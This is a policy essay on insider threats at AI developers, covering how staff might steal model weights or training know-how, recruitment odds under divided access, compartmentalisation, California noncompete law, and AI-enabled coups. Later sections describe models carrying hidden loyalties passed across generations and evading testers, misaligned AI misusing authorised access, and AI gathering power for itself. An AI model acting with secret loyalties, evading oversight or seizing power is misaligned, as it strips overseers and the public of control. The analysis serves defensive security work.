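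OpenAI's public promises are harder to assess. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a highly capable model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A critic argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the security principles in the 2025 version are too general to show how secure the company is and lack measures for holding it accountable. OpenAI (2026) has since published a second framework, which explains how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. A developer would best help readers judge which of CERT's patterns applies by disclosing how many people can copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

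### How weights differ from what CERT's thieves took

Nobody has tested whether insiders would steal model weights differently from how they stole the code, designs and customer lists in CERT's cases, so any conclusion about weights drawn from those cases is an inference.

The most obvious difference is size, since a frontier model takes up terabytes of storage. One terabyte is about 2,700 times what the average volunteer thief handed in during MITRE's 2009 experiment. RAND expects the size of weights to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This makes a thief more likely to fit the Ambitious Leader pattern, since they may need time to plan and help from the people who run the systems. But some engineers handle files of this size as part of their job, so copying the weights might look as routine for them as opening a design document did for most of CERT's lone thieves.

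Weights are also stored in only a few files, which favours the Entitled Independent. Stealing a trained model requires copying little more than one set of files, whereas copying a whole business may require material from several departments. But a developer can guard a few files much more tightly than thousands of documents. Limiting access to 20 people would be unworkable for ordinary source code, which most engineers have to read.

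A frontier model combines the work of many people on data, training methods and computing systems. Few of them could feel that they own the weights the way a programmer might feel that he owns code he wrote himself. This is weak evidence that someone who steals weights would fit the Ambitious Leader pattern better than the Entitled Independent. But controlling a model and knowing it closely can also produce a sense of ownership, so an engineer who had looked after one for a year might feel entitled to it even if hundreds of colleagues had contributed more.

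Weights are useless without chips and engineers, so an employee who takes a frontier model's weights to a small start-up may have no way to use them, whereas he could use a stolen customer list on his first day. An Ambitious Leader with a wealthy company or a government behind him is better placed to use them. Someone who only wants to use a model has easier options than stealing its weights. In 2026 a few contractors used Anthropic's models without permission but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

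The best objection is that the thief needs the chips only after the theft. He could copy the weights by himself and look for a sponsor later, much as Linwei Ding took Google's documents before he had his own company. He could also take them to another large AI developer, which would already have the chips and the staff. A sponsor outside the company also cannot replace an accomplice inside it, although CERT's Ambitious Leader class includes cases with either.

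Stolen weights are hard to sell openly because users can sometimes recognise a model from its answers, as they did with Miqu, a leaked Mistral model. By contrast, customers may never notice a stolen design that a manufacturer has built into its own product. A thief who wanted money would need a buyer willing to hide the purchase, and would probably look for one before stealing the weights. Such planning is more typical of the Ambitious Leader than of the Entitled Independent.

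But few of the thieves CERT studied meant to sell what they took, so the lack of an open market would have deterred few of them. Someone who wants a better job, or wants everyone to have the model, does not need a buyer. A rival could also run the model privately, where no customer would see its answers.

### How many people a theft needs

Several of these traits suggest that a thief would want an outside sponsor, but they are weak evidence of whether he would need help from colleagues. That probably depends more on the developer's rules, because he would need recruits, or a way around the rules, only if he could not copy the weights alone. This is an inference from CERT's hypothesis about divided access, which nobody has tested on AI developers.

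A worked example shows how large the effect could be. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose 1,000 people at a developer can each copy the weights without help, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in any year. The expected number of thefts is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 a year, or about one every ten years.

Now suppose the developer divides access so that a thief needs one recruit. He approaches colleagues one at a time. Each colleague has a 0.05 chance of joining him and a 0.2 chance of reporting him, which ends the plot. The remaining 0.75 is the chance that the colleague refuses but tells nobody, in which case the thief asks someone else. His chance of finding a recruit before anyone reports him is

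0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.75² × 0.05 + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.75) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 20%.

A colleague who refuses without reporting the attempt only delays the result, so the outcome depends on how likely colleagues are to join compared with how likely they are to report. With 0.1 attempts a year and a 0.2 chance that each succeeds, the expected number of thefts falls to 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. The developer would also hear about four failed attempts for every successful one.

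If the leader is the recruits' boss, they may be afraid to report him. If the chance of being reported is 0.02 instead of 0.2, he succeeds 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02) = 71% of the time. When a theft needs two recruits, he has to succeed twice, so his chance of success is the square of his chance with one recruit.

| Recruits needed | Success if the leader is an ordinary colleague | Success if the leader is the recruits' boss |
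|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One | 20% | 71% |
| Two | 4% | 51% |

On these numbers, requiring a second recruit cuts an ordinary employee's chance by four-fifths but a boss's by less than a third. Most employees are not bosses, so the effect on total thefts is limited. If 50 of the 1,000 people were bosses and the theft needed one recruit, the total would rise from 0.02 to about 0.023 thefts a year. The bosses, 5% of the staff, would commit about 16% of the thefts.

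The example is also relevant to the experts' dispute over numbers. Suppose the developer lets only 20 of the 1,000 people copy the weights, and each of them can do so alone. Those 20 would commit 0.002 thefts a year, a fiftieth of the original figure. If the other 980 are as willing to steal as before, those who want to steal could try to recruit one of the 20. With the same 20% chance of success, they would add 980 × 0.0001 × 0.2, or nearly 0.02 thefts a year. The total would be about a fifth of the original, and about 90% of thefts would involve recruitment. Restricting access could therefore make theft much rarer while making the Ambitious Leader the more common kind of thief.

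### Where the example could fail

The annual rate of 1 in 10,000 is the least certain number. At that rate, if five developers each had 1,000 people who could copy weights alone, the expected number of thefts over five years would be 2.5 in total, and the chance of no theft would be about 8%. The lack of a public case is mild evidence that the true rate is lower or that fewer people can copy weights alone, unless developers have missed or concealed thefts.

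The example also assumes that the rate stays the same when the developer changes its rules. Someone who would copy a file on impulse might never ask a colleague to commit a crime, in which case dividing access would prevent more than 80% of thefts. A more valuable model could raise the rate, because competitors and governments would have more reason to look for a willing employee. RAND warns that capable adversaries may train people and help them get hired, and such people would be far more likely to steal than the average researcher.

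Another assumption is that a thief with the necessary access always gets away with the weights. The developer might notice the copying and stop it, which would lower every figure in the example. A group might also be easier to catch than one person, as CERT expects, in which case dividing access would help more than it does in the example.

The thief in the example picks colleagues at random, but a real one would choose people he trusted. If each had a 0.2 chance of joining and a 0.05 chance of reporting, he would succeed 80% of the time. He could also hide what he was doing. RAND notes that recruiters can lie about who they are and tailor their story to an employee's beliefs, so that helping seems harmless or even admirable.

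The example also assumes that the thief never runs out of colleagues to ask. An ordinary employee would approach four people on average before someone joined or reported him. A boss would approach about 14, which is more than many teams contain. If each could ask only five people, the ordinary employee's chance of recruiting someone would be 15% and the boss's 22%. Most of the boss's advantage comes from being able to keep asking, so it would be much smaller in a small team.

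Colleagues who refuse to take part still know about the plot, and might report it weeks later or mention it to a friend. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is encouraging, but those who noticed did not necessarily report it, and in most cases apparently nobody noticed anything.

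Perhaps the most important assumption is that the second person has to be dishonest. Under a rule like Anthropic's, an honest colleague might approve a thief's request because the reason sounds sensible. Such a rule forces a thief to recruit an accomplice only if the approver understands the request well enough to refuse a bad one, or also watches what happens after approval.

The second party might be an AI model rather than a person. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that organisations should treat AI models with authorised access as possible insiders, because the models could misuse that access much as people do. Their memorandum concerns government agencies, and much of their evidence comes from research settings designed to provoke bad behaviour, but the point also applies to AI developers, which give their own models a growing share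 of the work. If an AI agent could give an approval that once needed a colleague, the thief might not need to recruit anyone. But the agent might be more willing than a colleague to report him, because it would have no career to protect.

The calculation for the boss assumes that his position changes only how often people report him. Staff may also be more willing to join a plot when their manager asks, especially if he presents it as an ordinary task. If the chance of joining were 0.1, he would succeed 83% of the time.

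A developer can weaken a boss's hold by letting staff report to someone he does not control. At level 4, RAND recommends telling employees how to go outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously and gives them more than one person to report to. It also recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, all frontier developers adopt internal controls that bind everyone up to the chief executive, but it does not commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations on its own. In the example, if outside reporting brought the chance of a report back up to 0.2, the boss would succeed no more often than anyone else.

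## Taking an AI developer's capabilities without the weights

An insider can take much of what makes an AI developer successful without copying any model weights. He may tell others how the developer trains its models, or leave for a rival with the colleagues who know the rest. He could also stay in his job and secretly use the developer's model for himself.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

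In their July 2026 RAND study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a developer's insights, in nine categories that include hacking, recruiting staff, breaking into buildings and compromising suppliers. RAND's earlier report on model weights described most of these methods.

Six of the methods are new, and five of these work because a person can see, hear or remember an insight. A former employee can share what he knows, and a stranger can draw secrets out of someone in friendly conversation. A spy can watch from outside a building, plant a device inside it or look over someone's shoulder. The sixth method is to poison training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

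A short conversation is enough to pass on some insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through one overheard phone call.

The study relies heavily on the opinions of 20 experts, who attended a workshop in May 2025 or gave their views separately. They rated how feasible each method would be for five groups of attackers, from amateurs with $1,000 to the most capable states. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, and they gave the highest priority to threats that work through people. The ratings show what these experts worry about, but they don't measure how often developers lose insights in these ways.

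A researcher who leaves with a secret training method resembles the Entitled Independent in most respects. He had authorised access and is leaving for a new job. He often helped to create the method, so he has reason to think of it as his, and he carries part of it in his head. The closest resemblance is that he needs no accomplice. Having helped to create the material is a weaker one, because it was no more typical of CERT's lone thieves than of its Ambitious Leaders.

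An employee who takes the method only in his memory leaves nothing in the logs for an employer to find, and he may not know that he has taken anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees might not recognise that their knowledge is proprietary. Someone who doesn't recognise this is not a thief under either CERT's definition or federal criminal law. The study's example of the risk from former employees is an indictment whose details match Linwei Ding's case. Ding uploaded documents, so his case is little help in judging what people take in memory alone.

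### How much a stolen method is worth

Better algorithms halved the computing power needed about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which gives a rough way to value a secret method. If the method cuts the computing power needed by a fraction *s*, it is worth

8 × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*)) months

of the field's average progress. A method that saves half the computing power is worth eight months, and one that saves 20% is worth about two and a half.

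Savings from separate methods multiply. Three methods that each save 20% would be worth nearly eight months combined if they work well together, so a rival has reason to want several researchers who know different methods.

The estimate is crude. If algorithms now improve faster than they did before 2023, the same saving in computing power equals fewer months of progress. Some insights also improve a model's capabilities in ways that this saving does not measure. The estimate is also an average, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some insights to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

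### Splitting up what staff know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and letting each employee see only the groups he needs. Their five security levels follow the pattern of RAND's levels for weights, and insiders first appear at level 3 in both.

A hypothetical case shows how the levels differ. Dr Chen, who chooses training data at an AI company, wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data.

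| Level | How the company separates knowledge | What Dr Chen gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any employee who can log in can open any team's files | The full recipe |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it, as a matter of habit | A summary from the other team's leader |
| 3 | Software enforces named compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreement | A summary without the techniques, sent through a channel that logs it |
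| 4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys | A similar summary, after two people approve it, with a hidden mark that would identify her copy if it leaked |
| 5 | Staff in the top compartments work in separate buildings and belong to only one compartment | A similar summary, which security staff hand over on a storage device |

These rules would do little to stop the person who invented the recipe from taking it, because he has to know it to do his job, but they limit how much else he can take. At level 5, even an insider recruited by a foreign state can reach only his own compartment. Anyone who wants the whole training process would need a person in each compartment. Strict separation should therefore make lone thieves less damaging and large thefts more like the work of an Ambitious Leader.

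The developer's own AI tools could undo compartmentalization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to the company's code might show users material from compartments they aren't allowed to access. An employee could then learn another team's secrets by asking the assistant, without recruiting anyone.

The stricter levels would also burden staff. Level 4 includes searches of people leaving secure areas, reviews of social media use and an obligation to report personal relationships that could create a conflict of interest. Level 5 bans remote work on the insights and may require staff to live on site. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would greatly reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. A company that adopted them might also lose the researchers it was trying to protect, since they could take jobs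 elsewhere.

### Where lawful hiring ends

A researcher who joins a rival may use his skills there but not his old employer's trade secrets, and he carries both with him.

California, where several leading AI developers are based, gives employees unusual freedom to change employers. Its ban on noncompete agreements dates from an 1872 statute, according to WSGR's *California Extends Prohibition on Noncompete Agreements* (2024). The ban, as printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), voids a contract to the extent that it stops anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business.

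The courts have read this broadly. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court struck down an agreement that barred an accountant from seeking business from his former employer's customers for a year. According to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, an appeals court voided similar restrictions in *Dowell v. Biosense Webster* (2009) and doubted that an employer could justify them as protection for trade secrets.

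The state has since strengthened the ban with a law that took effect in 2024 and applies it regardless of where and when someone signed the contract (Sullivan & Cromwell, *California Governor Signs New Legislation Expanding the State's Restrictions on Non-Competes*). An AI developer therefore can't count on avoiding the ban by having staff sign in another state. *California Doubles Down on Its Non-Compete Prohibition* (Devitt, Costello and O'Donnell, 2024) lists three exceptions, one of which covers the sale of a business. A developer that buys a start-up may be able to stop the founders from competing with it, but it cannot do the same to an ordinary researcher.

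A ban on working for rivals would give a departing researcher's knowledge time to become outdated. At the pace of progress from 2012 to 2023, a one-year ban would give the rest of the field time to match any method that saves less than about 65% of computing power. Developers in California can't enforce such a ban, so they have to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law. These still have force, since federal courts in California convicted both Ding and Anthony Levandowski of trade secret theft.

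The table is a rough guide to what counts as a federal crime. An employer can also bring a civil suit without having to persuade a prosecutor.

| What happens | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A researcher joins a rival and uses his general skill at training models | Lawful |
| He tells his new team a secret recipe that he remembers | Possibly theft, since the Justice Department has argued that memorising a trade secret can count |
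| He copies the recipe before he leaves, to use at the rival | Theft, if prosecutors can prove that it was a trade secret and that he had the required knowledge and intent |
| The rival hires his whole team | Lawful by itself |
| The rival asks the recruits to bring secret documents, and they agree | Conspiracy, once any of them acts on the plan |

The hardest cases fall between general skill and a remembered recipe. Suppose a researcher spends a year finding out that a promising training method fails, then moves to another company. He won't try the method again there, and nobody could expect him to. His new employer saves a year's work even if he tells it nothing about the method.

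### When a team leaves together

A lawful group departure can look much like the work of an Ambitious Leader. Suppose the head of a ten-person training team decides to found a company. He talks to investors for three months, sounds out his colleagues in private and registers the business. When his boss asks whether he is happy, he says yes. All ten then resign in the same week.

This scenario has the planning, recruits, deception and rival business that CERT associates with Ambitious Leaders, but no theft. It also resembles CERT's case of the head of public finance who took his staff to a competitor, though that was theft because they collected documents before leaving. If the ten AI researchers take no secrets, they commit no trade secret crime, but the employer might still sue their manager for recruiting staff while he worked there.

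Researchers who leave for a rival could still harm the developer as much as a theft would. Splitting the training process into five compartments can keep any one person from knowing all of it, but a rival that hired one researcher from each compartment would have staff who together knew all five parts. None of them would have opened a file outside their own job.

Resignations, meetings with investors and contact with a rival are poor evidence of a crime. Bulk copying, a sudden interest in another team's files or a message asking a recruit to bring documents would be stronger evidence. The judge who dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI likewise wanted facts showing misconduct by the new employer.

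Employees who quit together and agree to reconstruct a secret recipe from memory may leave the same records as an honest group, so a court would struggle to tell the two groups apart. An employer will miss the dishonest group if it waits for proof of copying, and will accuse many honest people if it treats every group departure as a conspiracy.

### Insiders who stay and use the model

Someone who wants power rather than a better job may have no reason to take anything out of the company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. It identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try.

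They start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can stall, and workers can strike. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

In the scenario, the head of an AI project gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has these systems build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which passes it on to the one after. Outside testers miss the loyalty because the project is far ahead of them technically. The armed forces adopt the models, which he eventually uses to take power.

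The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. It cites experiments with "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, as evidence that secret loyalties are feasible. The experiments make a hidden goal believable, but they are much weaker evidence that someone could pass it through several generations of models unnoticed.

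A less ambitious insider could also misuse a model without taking it out of the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that people inside AI companies might use internal models for large cyberattacks or maliciously modify them, perhaps together with a foreign government or a criminal group. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) distinguishes coups led by people from cases where a model gathers power for itself, which observers might mistake for a natural and beneficial development.

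### Objections to the coup scenario

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Davidson answered the objection that using AI to seize power sounds like science fiction. He noted that about 400 coups were attempted in the second half of the twentieth century and that more than 200 succeeded. This is good evidence that people try to seize power when they think they can. But those plotters generally had soldiers, so the figures provide little evidence about whether AI could replace soldiers.

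It is also unclear how much political advantage a very capable AI would give its owner. Davidson concedes that clever arguments seldom change people's minds, and that people trust sources they have known for years. He doubts that AI could talk anyone into anything, but thinks an assistant people consult every day might influence them slowly.

Hadshar lists further objections in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. AI may never become capable enough, or one developer may never get far enough ahead of the others. Voters, the media and existing leaders stand to lose from a coup and will resist it if they see it coming. A plotter may also hesitate to use an AI that could turn on him. She thinks the risk is high enough to be very concerning, though far from certain. Davidson adds that people may not see a coup coming, because someone could introduce a secret loyalty before anyone was looking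 for one.

One reader of the authors' post on the forum LessWrong questioned whether preventing such coups is desirable. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. If a human coup ruled out an AI takeover that otherwise had probability *p*, the expected loss would be 10% of that value with the coup and *p* without it. The coup would then be the lesser evil whenever *p* was above 10%.

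A reply in the same discussion identifies a weakness in this argument. A coup leader has to trust his AI, because most people oppose him and he can't easily use them to supervise it. An untrustworthy AI could take power for itself. If it hands power to him instead, it was probably safe enough that an AI takeover was already unlikely, and the coup would then have prevented much less than the reader assumed.

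Another reader asked why developers train "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals, since these would be the most useful to a plotter. The reply accepted that developers could probably do without them for most internal work, creating them only for particular tests and then deleting them. A third reader worried about hackers impersonating a trusted insider, which would leave the developer looking for a disloyal employee who did not exist.

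### Why both patterns fit badly

CERT's patterns describe people who take information for business advantage, usually on their way to another job. An insider who uses the model on the developer's own systems takes no information, so he falls outside CERT's definition of intellectual property theft. If he modifies the model, his conduct is closer to sabotage, though he need not want revenge. He also has no reason to resign, since he would lose access to the model.

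A 60-day review of departing staff would therefore miss him. An alert for large downloads would miss him too, because the model stays where it is. The developer would need records of what staff ask its models to do, how much computing power they use and who changes the training. A reviewer would still have to tell a secret project from a legitimate one, which is hard if the suspect decides which projects are legitimate.

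Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a measure that suits this problem better. At level 4, people in highly privileged jobs have to take holidays and rotate their duties, so that somebody else does their work for a while and may notice anything odd. This could expose an engineer who quietly runs his own project, though a chief executive could probably exempt himself from the rule.

The leader model may still apply in one respect, because the insider may need access that other people hold. An engineer who can use a model might be unable to change its training, assign it thousands of chips or switch off the monitoring. If different colleagues control these things, he has to recruit them, deceive them or obtain their permissions himself. A chief executive has authority over all of them, but he may still need several to carry out his orders, and any of them could refuse or report him.

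In the earlier worked example of recruitment, a plot could fail because a colleague reported it. AI could remove this obstacle, since a leader whose staff are AI systems that always obey him has no colleague who might report him. It therefore matters whether a developer's AI agents will refuse improper orders from its leaders, and whether people outside those leaders' control can check that they do.

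Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties and tighter security against insiders who tamper with training. They accept that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on his way to seizing power, but argue that he could not remove government oversight on his own. 80,000 Hours warns that this oversight could make a coup by government officials easier.
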